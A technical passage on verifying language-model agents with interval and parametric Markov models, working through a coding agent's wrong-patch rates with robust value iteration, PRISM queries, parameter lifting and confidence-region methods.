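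Many of the strongest models also don't provide the necessary probabilities. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* warns that newer reasoning models may not support every parameter. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message for the GPT-5 series, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Another user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that these models returned token probabilities with reasoning switched off, but an empty list when the answer had to follow a fixed schema. Scaffolds often require such a schema to parse the action.

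Without token probabilities, a team can send each state's prompt many times and count the answers. This brings back sampling error, so each action probability needs an interval, as the estimates from the logs do. But if the coding agent's prompt contains only the number of attempts left, collecting 200 answers for each of the three states takes 600 short queries, whereas observing 200 third attempts on the fast route would take about 1,600 complete runs.

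## Interval models for uncertain probabilities

The coding agent's logs give an estimated range of 1.8% to 10.5% for the chance of a wrong patch per attempt on the fast route, but its PRISM model uses the single value 0.05. An interval model instead gives each transition a lower and an upper bound on its probability, and the model checker computes a range for the answer.

An interval Markov chain is a tuple (S, s₀, T⁻, T⁺, L), where T⁻(s, s′) and T⁺(s, s′) are the lower and upper bounds on the probability of moving from s to s′. In each state, any distribution that respects the bounds is allowed. Such a distribution exists if the lower bounds sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1. An interval MDP has such bounds for every action, T⁻(s, a, s′) and T⁺(s, a, s′). It represents all ordinary MDPs that fit the bounds. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision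 Processes*, treat it as the best-known case of a robust MDP, a model whose transition probabilities come from a given set.

### The policy and nature

An interval MDP involves two choices. The policy picks an action, as in an ordinary MDP, and then a second player, called nature, picks one of the distributions allowed for that action. Nature is only a device for finding the worst case, where it works against the policy, and the best case, where it works with the policy.

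Volk and colleagues show the effect on the Orchard game. With a fair die, the best policy wins with probability 0.6314. They then let the probability of each face lie anywhere between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of exactly 1/6. The winning probability falls to 0.4315 under the least favorable probabilities in these intervals and rises to 0.7961 under the most favorable. The uncertainty per throw is less than three percentage points either way, but it accumulates over more than 20 rounds into a range of 36 points. The coding agent has much wider intervals but makes at most three attempts.

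### Robust value iteration

Ordinary value iteration averages the values of the next states with known probabilities. Robust value iteration first looks for the worst allowed distribution. For the highest probability of reaching a bad state, the equation becomes

x(s) = max over actions a of max over allowed p of Σ p(s′) · x(s′)

To find the lowest guaranteed probability of success, nature minimises the sum while the policy still maximises.

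The inner problem looks hard because there can be a huge number of extreme distributions. With eleven possible outcomes, each between 1/12 and 3/12, there are 2,772. But sorting the outcomes is enough to find the worst one. Suppose the coding agent always takes the fast route, and take the intervals that hold together with 95% confidence: 50–69% for a correct patch, 1.8–10.5% for a wrong one and 26–44% for a rejection. For the worst-case chance of a wrong patch, the calculation goes as follows:

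1. Sort the outcomes from worst to best. A wrong patch has value 1. A rejection comes next, because a later attempt may still produce a wrong patch. A correct patch has value 0.
2. Give each outcome its lower bound: 0.018, 0.26 and 0.50. These sum to 0.778, so 0.222 remains.
3. Raise the worst outcome as far as its upper bound allows. The wrong patch goes up to 0.105, and 0.135 remains.
4. Continue with the next outcome. The rejection takes all of the 0.135 and ends at 0.395, below its upper bound of 0.44. The correct patch stays at 0.50.

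Reversing the order gives the best case, with probabilities of 0.69 for a correct patch, 0.292 for a rejection and 0.018 for a wrong patch. Working backwards from the last attempt then gives the chance of a wrong patch:

| Attempts left | best case | point estimate | worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.050 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.018 + 0.292 × 0.018 = 0.023 | 0.0675 | 0.105 + 0.395 × 0.105 = 0.146 |
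| 3 | 0.018 + 0.292 × 0.023 = 0.025 | 0.0736 | 0.105 + 0.395 × 0.146 = 0.163 |

The worst case of 16.3% is more than twice the point answer of 7.36%. Most of the gap comes from uncertainty about the rate of wrong patches. If the rejection rate were known to be exactly 0.35, the worst case would still be 15.5%. To narrow the range, the team needs a better estimate of how often the fast route submits a wrong patch.

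### Whether the preferred route changes

On the careful route, the joint intervals are 32–59% for a correct patch, 0.004–7.4% for a wrong one and 40–67% for a rejection. The worst allowed distribution is 0.32, 0.074 and 0.606. The next table compares three policies:

| Attempts 1, 2, 3 | correct, point | correct, guaranteed | wrong, point | wrong, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast, fast, fast | 88.4% | 77.6% | 7.4% | 16.3% |
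| careful, fast, fast | 88.7% | 74.3% | 4.6% | 16.3% |
| careful, careful, careful | 82.4% | 63.1% | 1.8% | 14.6% |

If the team wants as many correct patches as possible, point estimates slightly favor starting on the careful route, but with intervals, starting on the fast route guarantees 3.3 percentage points more.

Part of the reason is that the logs contain half as many careful attempts as fast ones, so the probability intervals for careful attempts are wider. With 200 careful attempts in the same proportions, the guarantee for "careful, fast, fast" would rise to about 77%, almost level with "always fast". A robust policy therefore tends to avoid actions with little data, even when they may be better. This is sensible for a decision the team must make now, but if the team then stops trying the careful route, it never collects the data that could change the result.

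"Always careful" remains the best policy for minimizing wrong patches, but its advantage shrinks from a factor of four to less than two percentage points. The team cannot claim for either route that fewer than 5% of runs end with a wrong patch.

### What the bounds guarantee

If every true transition probability lies in its interval, the true answer lies between the computed bounds. For "always fast", the true share of wrong patches is then between 2.5% and 16.3%. All six intervals hold together with 95% confidence, so the bounds do too. Limits used in a formal claim should be rounded outwards, because even slight inward rounding invalidates the guarantee.

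The bounds don't indicate which values inside them are likely. The worst case assumes that the rates of correct and wrong patches are both at their least favourable limits, which is less likely than either alone, so the range is wider than necessary for a single question. Two hundred attempts on the fast route make up about 136 runs, 10 of which end with a wrong patch. A direct 95% interval for that share is about 3.6% to 13.1%. The interval model is useful for quantities that the runs don't measure directly, such as the results of a mixture of routes or a fourth attempt.

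Like the intervals, the bounds cover only sampling error, not a missing state or a change in the agent's tasks.

### The cost of separate choices

In an interval MDP, nature chooses the transition probabilities separately for each state-action pair. This property, called (s, a)-rectangularity, can make the computed worst case worse than anything that could really happen. The coding model assumes that the fast route has the same probabilities on every attempt, but an interval model allows the three unknowns to differ.

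This doesn't affect the worst-case total share of wrong patches, because the same distribution is worst on all three attempts. But it does affect the worst-case probability that the agent submits a wrong patch on its third attempt. If nature chooses separately for each attempt, it can set the rejection rate to 0.44 on the first two and the wrong-patch rate to 0.105 on the third, which gives a probability of 0.44² × 0.105, or 2.0%. A single distribution can't include both rates, because a correct patch has probability at least 0.50. The highest probability it can give is 0.395² × 0.105, or 1.6%. The gap can be much larger in models that use one unknown in many places, and parametric models can avoid it.

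The reward a policy can guarantee also depends on whether nature picks the uncertain probability before or after seeing the action. Suilen and colleagues describe a choice between two actions that depend on the same unknown probability, which lies between 0.1 and 0.9. A high value lowers the expected reward of the first action, and a low value lowers that of the second. If nature sees the action first, the policy can guarantee an expected reward of only 55. If nature has to pick first, the policy can guarantee 75 by tossing a coin between the actions.

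Model checkers allow separate choices because they make the calculation easy. Value iteration then only needs to solve a small sorting problem for each state. Grand-Clément (2024) proves in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, in general, this approach works only if nature's choices are independent at least between states. Without that independence, even computing the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard, according to Suilen and colleagues' survey, so no known method is fast on all such models.

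### Choosing once or at every visit

The server agent from the earlier example has a single working state, which it visits about 1,000 times per run. Nature could pick one distribution for that state and keep it, which describes a fixed probability that nobody knows exactly. It could also pick a new distribution at each check, which describes a probability that may drift during the run.

Both versions give the same bounds on expected costs and on the probability of ever reaching a target. The worst distribution in a state depends only on the values of the next states, which are the same at every visit, so changing the distribution between visits can't make the result worse. With a step limit, the values also depend on how many steps are left. For example, a slow but reliable tool may be the worst outcome near the limit and the best one long before it. Bounds computed step by step are still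 safe, but they can be wider than necessary if the probabilities are fixed. The two versions can also differ when the policy can't observe the whole state.

Accounting for drift therefore takes no extra work for many of the questions a team would ask. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, let nature's choice of probabilities depend on the entire run so far. The bounds therefore cover an agent whose chance of success falls after each failure, as long as the probabilities stay inside the intervals. If the coding agent's rejection rate rises to 50% after a first rejection, it is outside the interval of 26–44% and the guarantee no longer applies.

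### Lower bounds of zero

If the interval for a transition's probability has a lower bound of zero, the transition may not exist. If the server agent made 1,000 recorded checks without raising an alarm, the intervals for correct and false alarms both start at zero. Nature can then set both probabilities to zero, so the agent waits forever. The minimum probability that a run ends is 0, and the maximum expected number of checks is infinite.

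If the logs contain just one correct alarm, the 95% interval for the probability of a correct alarm starts at about 0.0025%. The agent then eventually raises an alarm with probability 1, after at most about 40,000 checks on average. This single observation raises the minimum probability of an eventual alarm from 0 to 1, whereas raising the lower bound from 0.0025% to 0.005% would leave that minimum at 1.

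Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP stable if every transition either has a lower bound above zero or is impossible. In a stable model, nature can change the probabilities but not which transitions are possible. The tool can therefore use the graph alone to find the states that reach the target with probability 0 or 1, as in an ordinary MDP. In an unstable model, nature can also remove transitions. *Qualitative reachability for open interval Markov chains* explains how to turn such a model into an ordinary MDP with one choice for each possible set of remaining transitions, but the number of choices can grow exponentially.

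The difference is greatest for rules about behaviour that never ends, such as "the agent keeps checking the server, and it always returns to a working state after a failure". A tool checks such a rule by translating it into an automaton, a small machine that follows the run and records its progress towards satisfying the rule. Some automata have to guess how the run will continue. Bahmani and colleagues prove that in stable models, automata designed for ordinary MDPs give correct answers despite this guessing. In unstable models, the guesses must work against an opponent who sees them, so the tool needs a more restricted and often larger type of automaton.

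A common shortcut also fails in unstable models. For an ordinary MDP, a tool can first find the states from which some policy makes the rule certain to hold, and then compute the chance of reaching them. In an example from Bahmani and colleagues, the shortcut gives 1/3. The true guarantee is 2/3, because nature can keep the run away from those states only by sending it around a loop that satisfies the rule.

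They tested their two algorithms for stable models on a simulated drone and a simulated space shuttle, using models with up to 14.9 million transitions. One is a form of value iteration with a lower and an upper sequence. The other repeatedly fixes nature's choices, computes the best policy against them and updates those choices. On a model with 1,600 states, the second algorithm settled after about five rounds, although each round took longer.

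Bahmani and colleagues argue that learned models are naturally stable because every observed transition gets a positive probability. This holds only if the team leaves out every unobserved transition, and for a safety question, one of those may be the forbidden action. If the team includes it with an interval such as 0 to 5.3%, the joint interval after no occurrences in 100 attempts, the model is unstable.

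Lower bounds of zero do little harm for many agents. The coding agent stops after three attempts whatever the transition probabilities are, so robust value iteration works in the same way. Problems arise mainly in agents with no limit on the number of calls, and for these, adding a limit to the scaffold is simpler than trying to prove that a rare exit exists.

### Computing costs

Each pass of robust value iteration sorts the next states of every action, which adds little to the running time of an ordinary pass. The problem's theoretical complexity is less settled. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) studies discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less. For a broad class of models that includes interval MDPs, the worst case of a fixed policy can be computed in polynomial time. Deciding whether any policy reaches a given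 threshold is in NP, so a proposed policy is quick to check. A polynomial-time method for finding such a policy would also solve parity games, a type of two-player game for which no polynomial-time method was known when the paper appeared.

Bahmani and colleagues prove that checking rules about endless behaviour can take much longer. For a rule written in linear temporal logic (LTL), even deciding whether an interval MDP satisfies it with probability 0 or 1 takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. With a suitable automaton and a stable model, it takes polynomial time.

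None of this is a practical problem for a model with a few dozen states. The early-stopping error of ordinary value iteration matters more, because it also affects interval models. Bahmani and colleagues give an example in which the lower sequence quickly reaches the correct value of 0.1 while the upper sequence stays at 1 forever. They fix this by multiplying the upper values by a number slightly below 1 in each pass.

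### Interval models in PRISM and Storm

PRISM has supported interval Markov chains and interval MDPs since version 4.8, released in July 2023. The current version is PRISM 4.11, from October 2026. To convert the coding agent's model, the team replaces the numbers in its two commands with intervals:

```
[fast] stage=0 & left>0 ->
    [0.50,0.69]     : (stage'=1)
  + [0.018,0.105]   : (stage'=2)
  + [0.26,0.44]     : (left'=left-1);

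[careful] stage=0 & left>0 ->
    [0.32,0.59]     : (stage'=1)
  + [0.00004,0.074] : (stage'=2)
  + [0.40,0.67]     : (left'=left-1);
```

Queries now need two words, as PRISM's *Uncertain Models*, a manual page on properties, explains. The first states what the policy does and the second what nature does. For the property `F "wrong"`, the four combinations give these results:

| Query | policy | nature | result |
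|---|---|---|---|
| `Pmaxmax=?` | raises the probability | raises it | 16.3% |
| `Pmaxmin=?` | raises it | lowers it | 2.5% |
| `Pminmax=?` | lowers it | raises it | 14.6% |
| `Pminmin=?` | lowers it | lowers it | 0.006% |

If the language model picks the route, a safety claim needs `Pmaxmax`. If the scaffold fixes the route, `Pminmax` is the right query, because the team controls the policy but not the unknown probabilities. For a failure, the minimum in `Pmaxmin` selects the most favourable probabilities, so the query is less cautious than it looks.

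When two modules take a step together, PRISM multiplies their intervals and treats them as independent, according to *Uncertain Models*, a page on PRISM's modelling language. This needs some care when the modules are copies of the same agent, because the copies share one unknown error rate but the model allows a different rate for each.

In Storm, the team can build the interval model in Python and choose robust or cooperative mode before checking it. To build an interval model of a die, Volk and colleagues only had to change the probabilities in their code. In 2024, Suilen and colleagues considered PRISM slightly ahead of Storm for interval models and Storm ahead for parametric ones.

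### Other ways to describe the uncertainty

Intervals limit each probability separately, whereas an L1 ball limits the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities in a row. If this sum is at most d, then in the worst case d/2 of probability moves from the best outcomes to the worst one.

Weissman's bound, the standard one for such a ball, does not depend on how rare an outcome is, and neither does Hoeffding's. With 95% confidence for both routes together, it gives d = 0.23 for the fast route. The chance of a wrong patch per attempt could then be as high as 16.7%, and the worst case over three attempts is about 25%. Exact intervals are therefore the better choice here for rare failures.

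A likelihood region contains all distributions under which the observed counts are not too improbable. It usually fits the data more closely than a set of separate intervals, but finding the worst distribution requires more than sorting. Another option is a finite list of complete models, one of which applies for the whole run. For example, the list might have one model for easy bugs and one for hard bugs. This keeps the probabilities consistent with each other, but the best policy may then have to remember the run so far and make random choices, since early outcomes give evidence about which model applies.

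### A study with a learned component

No published study appears to have applied interval MDPs to a language-model agent. The closest comparison is *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025), which studies systems that steer by camera. It splits such a system into a black box, whose estimates of the surroundings are random, and a known part, which consists of the controller and the physics. A language-model agent has a similar structure, with the model call as the black box and the scaffold as the known part.

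In their first test, Peper and colleagues simulated a vehicle that has to reach a target on a 12-by-12-unit map within 100 steps without hitting either of two barriers. The vehicle knows its own position but gets noisy estimates of the target's position. They divided the map into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. They computed Clopper-Pearson intervals from these estimates, dividing the permitted error among the possible estimates, and used PRISM to check the resulting interval MDP, which has about 16,000 transitions.

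With 95% confidence intervals, the guaranteed chance of success was 69% from the corner farthest from the target and 84% from a starting point near the target. The real system succeeded in every run of four test sets under the original conditions, and the 99% confidence interval for its success rate had a lower bound of 99.5%. The bounds that PRISM computed for this comparison ran from 58% to 100%. They were correct but too loose to support a claim of even a 90% success rate.

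Much of this gap probably comes from the tiles rather than a lack of data. The model covered all the real runs, but only about a fifth of the transitions out of a typical state matched real ones. The guaranteed chance of success rose from 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide to 69.5% at 0.75 units and 99.98% at 0.5 units. The last number is hard to reconcile with the 69% to 84% in the main results, which used the same tile size and confidence level. Still, the trend suggests that a coarse state abstraction can weaken a guarantee more than a few hundred missing observations would.

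The second test used a neural network that estimates a car's position from noisy images. The car has to build up momentum to climb a steep hill. Peper and colleagues give a guarantee of 99.91%, but only for two starting states. In both, the car is already close to the goal and moving towards it at or near top speed, so we learn little from the result about the difficult part of the task.

Peper and colleagues also tested whether the intervals still fit after conditions changed. For each tile, they computed a Dirichlet posterior from new data and used it to calculate the probability that the true distribution lies inside the old intervals. The median probability over all tiles was between 0.65 and 0.78 under the original conditions and 0 in ten environments with a systematic error in the estimates. The separation is clear, but the changes were large enough to reduce the success rate to between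 2.5% and 50.5%. They excluded smaller changes because they could not tell whether these still fitted the model. The median can also be high when the intervals fit poorly in up to half of the tiles. Their theorem for new environments covers only their most conservative method.

A software team could copy the first part of this design by restarting its agent from saved states and counting the outcomes. Collecting 200 outcomes in each of 576 states would take 115,200 model calls, or several times as many if each outcome requires a whole attempt. The coding agent has only three working states, so 200 attempts per route in each state would total 1,200 attempts.

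*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) computes worst-case bounds for language-model agents when the correlations between events are unknown. Its monitor receives the probabilities of individual events from classifiers, such as the chance that a document contains personal data, and treats them as known. Suppose an action is unsafe only if two documents both contain personal data, and each does with probability 10%. The risk is 1% if the documents are independent, but 10% if they are copies of each other. The monitor uses a linear program to find the highest risk over all possible correlations. An interval model of an agent would also account for the possibility that the 10% is wrong.

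## Parametric models for unknown probabilities

An interval MDP allows the fast route's rejection rate to differ between attempts, even though the scaffold sends the same kind of request to the same language model each time. A parametric Markov model replaces each unknown probability with a symbol, called a parameter, and uses the same symbol wherever that probability occurs. Each transition probability is then a polynomial in the parameters, such as r or 1 − b − r. Choosing a number for every parameter turns the model into an ordinary Markov chain or MDP. A region is a set of such choices, usually given by one interval per parameter.

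For the coding agent, let b be the probability that an attempt on the fast route submits a wrong patch, and r the probability of a rejection. In PRISM, the team declares both as constants without values:

```
const double b;
const double r;

[fast] stage=0 & left>0 ->
    1-b-r : (stage'=1)
  + b     : (stage'=2)
  + r     : (left'=left-1);
```

An agent that always takes the fast route submits a wrong patch on the first attempt with probability b, on the second with rb and on the third with r²b. The total is

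b(1 + r + r²)

With b = 0.05 and r = 0.35, this gives the 7.36% from before. Without a limit on attempts, the sum has infinitely many terms and equals b/(1 − r), or 7.69%. Removing the limit would raise the rate of wrong patches by only 0.3 percentage points.

In the formula, a rise of one percentage point in b raises the result by about 1.5 points, while the same rise in r raises it by less than 0.1. The team therefore benefits more from checking more of the submitted patches against hidden tests than from counting more rejections.

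### One unknown in several places

Suppose a reviewer approves a certain kind of patch with probability p, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The scaffold calls the reviewer twice, and the two calls are independent. The probability that the first call approves and the second rejects is p(1 − p), which ranges from 0.24 at p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 to 0.25 at p = 0.5.

If each call gets its own value, the first can approve with probability 0.6 and the second reject with probability 0.6, so the probability of both is 0.36. If the two probabilities are 0.4 instead, the result is 0.16. Separate intervals therefore produce a range of 0.16 to 0.36, although the true probability can only lie between 0.24 and 0.25.

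Sharing p between calls narrows the range of a probability when a higher p makes one step of a run more likely and another less likely. The probability that both calls approve, however, lies between 0.16 and 0.36 with or without sharing, because the same value of p is the worst one for both calls.

### State elimination

Larger models need a systematic way to find the formula. In *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the standard method to work by Daws, who treated the chain like an automaton and converted it into a regular expression. The tool removes one state at a time. To remove a state s, it takes every state u that leads to s and every state v that follows s, and adds

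T(u, s) · T(s, v) / (1 − T(s, s))

to the probability of moving directly from u to v. The division accounts for runs that stay in s for a while before they leave.

One example is a coding agent with one review per attempt and no limit on attempts. As before, ε is the model's error rate, and p_a and p_r are the review's rates of approving wrong patches and rejecting right ones. The working states are "write", "right patch" and "wrong patch".

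1. Remove "wrong patch". The state "write" now leads directly to a wrong submission with probability ε · p_a, and back to itself with probability ε(1 − p_a).
2. Remove "right patch". This adds a transition to a correct submission with probability (1 − ε)(1 − p_r), and (1 − ε)p_r to the loop at "write".
3. Remove the loop by dividing by 1 minus its probability.

The probability of ending with a wrong patch is

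ε · p_a / (ε · p_a + (1 − ε)(1 − p_r))

With ε = 0.2 and p_a = p_r = 0.25, this is 0.05/0.65, or 7.69% again.

Each removal multiplies and adds expressions that earlier removals have made longer. As Chi and colleagues note, the resulting polynomials can have exponentially many terms. Suppose an agent passes through 20 stages, can be in either of two modes in each stage, and may fail at any point. If every transition has its own symbol, the formula for success, when multiplied out, has one term per path, or more than a million terms. *Accelerating Parametric Probabilistic Verification* (2013) introduced a better way to factor the polynomials, which made the method much more scalable. Later tools also choose the order of removal carefully.

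An MDP adds another difficulty because the best policy can change with the parameters. Chi and colleagues give the example of a cloud service that admits a request with probability p, then either repairs the fault locally, which succeeds with probability q, or migrates the request to another machine. At p = 0.7 and q = 0.4, repair gives a 39.7% chance of success and migration 32.1%. At q = 0.2, migration is better, with a 40.9% chance. The answer is therefore two formulas and a boundary between the parameter regions where each applies. A model with many states and actions can have a large number of these regions.

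### Good values, bad values and safe regions

Suppose the team requires that fewer than 5% of runs end with a wrong patch. From the logs, b lies between 1.8% and 10.5% and r between 26% and 44%. The team can ask several things about this region:

- Does any value in the region satisfy the requirement? This is the feasibility problem. The answer is yes, since b = 2% and r = 30% give 2.8%.
- Do all values satisfy it? This is the verification problem. The answer is no, because the measured values themselves give 7.4%.
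- Which part of the region is safe? The requirement holds exactly where b < 0.05/(1 + r + r²). This limit on b falls from 3.8% at r = 26% to 3.1% at r = 44%.

Feasibility is useful when the team can change a parameter. If the model still writes a wrong patch 20% of the time, the review must let through fewer than about one in six wrong patches, instead of one in four. The team can then test candidate reviewers against that target before building them into the agent.

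*Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues, 2019) describes two exact methods for such questions. One gives the model's equations directly to a solver for arithmetic constraints. The other first derives the formula and gives that to the solver. Many methods also require that no value in the region makes a possible transition impossible, which corresponds to requiring an interval model to be stable.

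Exact answers can take a great deal of computation. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2025) summarises the known complexity results. For reachability in parametric MDPs, feasibility is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem is NP-hard and can be solved in polynomial space. Verification is the complementary problem, since it fails exactly when some parameter value violates the property. For an ordinary MDP, computing reachability probabilities takes only polynomial time.

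Some models are much easier to check than the worst case. If raising a parameter never lowers the result, the tool needs to check only one end of that parameter's interval. The coding agent's formula rises with both b and r, so its maximum over the region is at the corner where both are highest. Mertens and colleagues also prove rules for checking components separately. In their example, the sender has a collision with probability below 0.1. Given that bound, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8, and given that second bound, the receiver gets it with probability at least 0.7. Together these results guarantee the 0.7 bound for the whole system without the tool having to build the combined model.

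### Parameter lifting

Parameter lifting avoids the long formula. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022), a survey, divides it into two steps, which work as follows for the reviewer:

1. Give each state its own copy of the parameter. The two calls then have separate approval probabilities, p₁ and p₂.
2. In each state, replace the interval with two actions, one for its lower end and one for its upper end. The result is an ordinary MDP, and its minimum and maximum probabilities enclose every value that the original model can produce.

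For the reviewer, these bounds are 0.16 and 0.36. An interval model loses the same precision, but here the tool can reduce the loss by dividing the region and repeating the computation on each part. With p between 0.4 and 0.5, the upper bound is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the other half gives the same bound. Dividing the region into four parts lowers the overall upper bound to 0.275, and eight parts lower it to 0.2625. Four parts are enough to prove that the probability is below 0.28, and more parts bring the bound closer to the true maximum of 0.25.

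Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in an earlier paper, also called *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*. They handled models with millions of states and thousands of parametric transitions, and could quickly classify at least 95% of the parameter space as safe or unsafe. The remainder lies near the boundary between safe and unsafe regions, where the space has to be divided into very small parts. If the original model is an MDP, lifting produces a two-player game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the parameter values.

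Checking only the ends of an interval is valid if no transition probability contains a parameter squared or raised to a higher power. Suppose a modeller merges the two review calls into one step with probability p(1 − p). On the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, lifting would get 0.24 at both ends and miss the true maximum of 0.25. This problem can arise in the method of *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026), which merges chains of steps. The method therefore requires the merged steps to use different parameters, and adds auxiliary parameters where they do not. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) uses a finer approximation inside a similar loop of checking and dividing, and also allows parameters restricted to whole numbers.

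### Guarantees from sampled parameter values

Another way to avoid the exact formula is to fit a simple one. Chi and colleagues draw random parameter values, run an ordinary model checker for each, and look for the polynomial whose largest error λ on these samples is smallest. If the polynomial has a fixed form, this is a linear program. The number of samples has to be at least

(2/ε) · (ln(1/η) + m)

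where m is the number of unknowns in the linear program. With confidence 1 − η, the error is then at most λ for all but a share ε of the parameter values. (This ε is unrelated to the error rate of the language model.)

For the cloud service, the four unknowns are λ and the three coefficients of a linear formula in p and q. With ε = η = 0.05, 280 samples are enough, regardless of how many states the model has. Chi and colleagues obtain the formula −0.323 + 0.912p + 0.352q with a margin of 0.082, for p between 0.2 and 0.9 and q between 0.2 and 0.8.

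The exceptions matter for safety because the worst values of a safety property often lie in a corner of the region. At p = q = 0.2, where the service is least reliable, the exact probability of success is 4.1%, but the linear formula gives −7.0%. This error of 0.111 is larger than the margin, which the guarantee allows for up to 5% of the region. The 5% is also measured under the distribution used for sampling, here a uniform one, and an agent's true error rate is not drawn from that distribution. The method is well suited to plotting a result or searching for good settings, but a claim about every value in a region needs lifting or an exact method.

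Most of the paper's experiments concern the search for good settings. Chi and colleagues compared an existing sampling-based optimizer with DIRECT, an algorithm that repeatedly divides the region into rectangles and examines the most promising ones. DIRECT solved fewer of the 2,997 benchmarks, but it was usually faster and often found slightly better values when both methods succeeded.

### From confidence intervals to a range for the answer

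*Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (2021) describes how to obtain a confidence interval for a model-checking result from logs. The tool FACT automates the method, which computes an interval for each unknown transition probability from observed counts, derives the formula for the property, and then searches for the smallest and largest values of the formula within those intervals.

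For the coding agent's total share of wrong patches, this gives an upper limit of 16.3%, the same as the interval model. The search must satisfy the limits on all three outcomes. With only the limits on b and r, it would give 17.2%, which requires correct patches to be rarer than their interval allows. For a wrong patch on the third attempt, the formula r²b avoids the interval model's overestimate.

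FACT has the weaknesses of both its parts. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that the formula step ran into state explosion. Intervals should also widen as the confidence level rises, but FACT's did not always do so. The researchers suspect that its optimizer could not handle the very small probabilities involved. They add that the intervals are conservative by design and so not necessarily wrong. Forbidden actions by agents are also rare, so a team should compare FACT's results at several confidence levels before relying on one.

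Pooling the counts, as in the coding model, works only when two transitions have exactly the same probability. Schnitzer and colleagues' method also covers transitions with different probabilities that depend on the same parameters.

Suppose the language model submits a wrong patch with probability θ₁ on easy bugs and θ₂ on hard ones. In three repositories, 20%, 50% and 80% of the bugs are hard. The share of wrong patches is 0.8θ₁ + 0.2θ₂ in the first repository, 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ in the second and 0.2θ₁ + 0.8θ₂ in the third. Based on logs, the first share is between 4% and 6% and the third is between 10% and 14%, but the agent has never worked in the second repository. The second share is the average of the other two, so it must lie between 7% and 10%. An ordinary interval model, which bounds each share separately, would use 0 to 100% for the second repository.

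In general, each measured interval constrains the parameters, and the parameter values that satisfy every constraint form a confidence region. If all the intervals hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, the region contains the true parameters with at least 95% confidence. Solving the problem exactly is again NP-hard, because each parameter must have the same value everywhere it appears. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore compute the smallest and largest value of each transition probability over the region, then solve the resulting interval MDP as usual. This takes two linear programs per distinct expression. If parameters are multiplied together, the method first bounds each product with linear constraints.

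They tested this in PRISM with 100,000 simulated runs per benchmark and 99.9% confidence:

| Benchmark | states | with pooled counts only | with shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover, probability | 191,868 | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| aircraft, probability | 39,028 | 0.745 to 0.906 | 0.805 to 0.865 |
| betting game, expected reward | 13,500 | 14.4 to 65.3 | 25.8 to 28.7 |

The rover communicates over satellite channels of unknown reliability, and its position determines how much it depends on each one. The model's 643 different transition expressions share six parameters, so observations in one place also provide information about many others. In this example, the method raises the lower bound from an uninformative 0 to 0.488, while computing time increases only from 92 to 115 seconds. The method is less practical when there are many different expressions. The largest benchmark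 had 185,209 of them, and the computation did not finish within two hours.

These gains are probably close to the best case, because the simulated data came from models with exactly the assumed structure. In the example with three repositories, the shares of hard bugs would themselves be estimates, and two levels of difficulty might not be enough.

The method partly tests the structure. Suppose the team later measures between 15% and 20% wrong patches in the second repository. Then no values of θ₁ and θ₂ fit all three intervals, so the confidence region is empty. If the structure were right and the intervals had 95% joint confidence, the region would be empty at most 5% of the time. An empty region is therefore evidence of misspecification, which separate intervals would not reveal. The team can then return to the ordinary intervals. A nonempty region does not prove that the structure is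 right, because wide intervals are compatible with many wrong models.

### Formulas for language-model loops

Three recent papers derive formulas of this kind for agents or similar loops. *The 4/δ Bound* covers a pipeline that generates and verifies code. Wang (2026), in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, adds actions that ruin the task, and Zhao and colleagues include the cost of checking. All the formulas rely on some form of independence:

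| Source | Loop | Result | Independence assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The 4/δ Bound* | four stages, each repeated until it succeeds | 4/δ steps on average | every try succeeds with the same probability δ, whatever happened before |
| Wang | L stages, in which a call makes progress (p), ruins the task (π) or changes nothing | success with probability (p/(p + π))^L | within a stage, the outcomes and costs of calls are independent and identically distributed |
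| Zhao and colleagues, local checks | n steps, with t checks per attempt | a step accepts a wrong result with probability q | attempts are independent, and so are the checks once we know whether the result is right |
| Zhao and colleagues, checkpoints | n steps, with a check after every k | cost (n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)^(−k) | errors in different steps are independent, and the check is perfect |

Whether real retries are independent is a question for measurement, but part of each formula's behaviour follows from the structure of the loop alone.

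*The 4/δ Bound* uses one success probability δ for all four stages, although the success rates it collects from other studies range from 0.36 to 0.88. If the stages have different rates, the average number of steps is the sum of 1/δ over the stages. For example, if three stages succeed with probability 0.8 and one with 0.3, the average is 7.1 steps, while using the mean success rate in 4/δ gives 5.9. The model also assumes that a failure only repeats the current stage. If every failure sent the agent back to the start, the average at δ = 0.5 would be 30 steps instead of 8.

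The paper supports its result with 90,000 trials, all of which succeeded. These trials are random draws from the mathematical model's own probability distributions and involve no language model, so they check the arithmetic but not the assumptions. They also don't justify the paper's bound on long runs, which it recommends for setting timeouts. At δ = 0.5, the bound puts the chance of needing more than 10 steps below 1%, but the correct value is 17%, the chance of at most three successes in 10 tries. A timeout that stops fewer than 1% of runs has to allow at least 17 steps.

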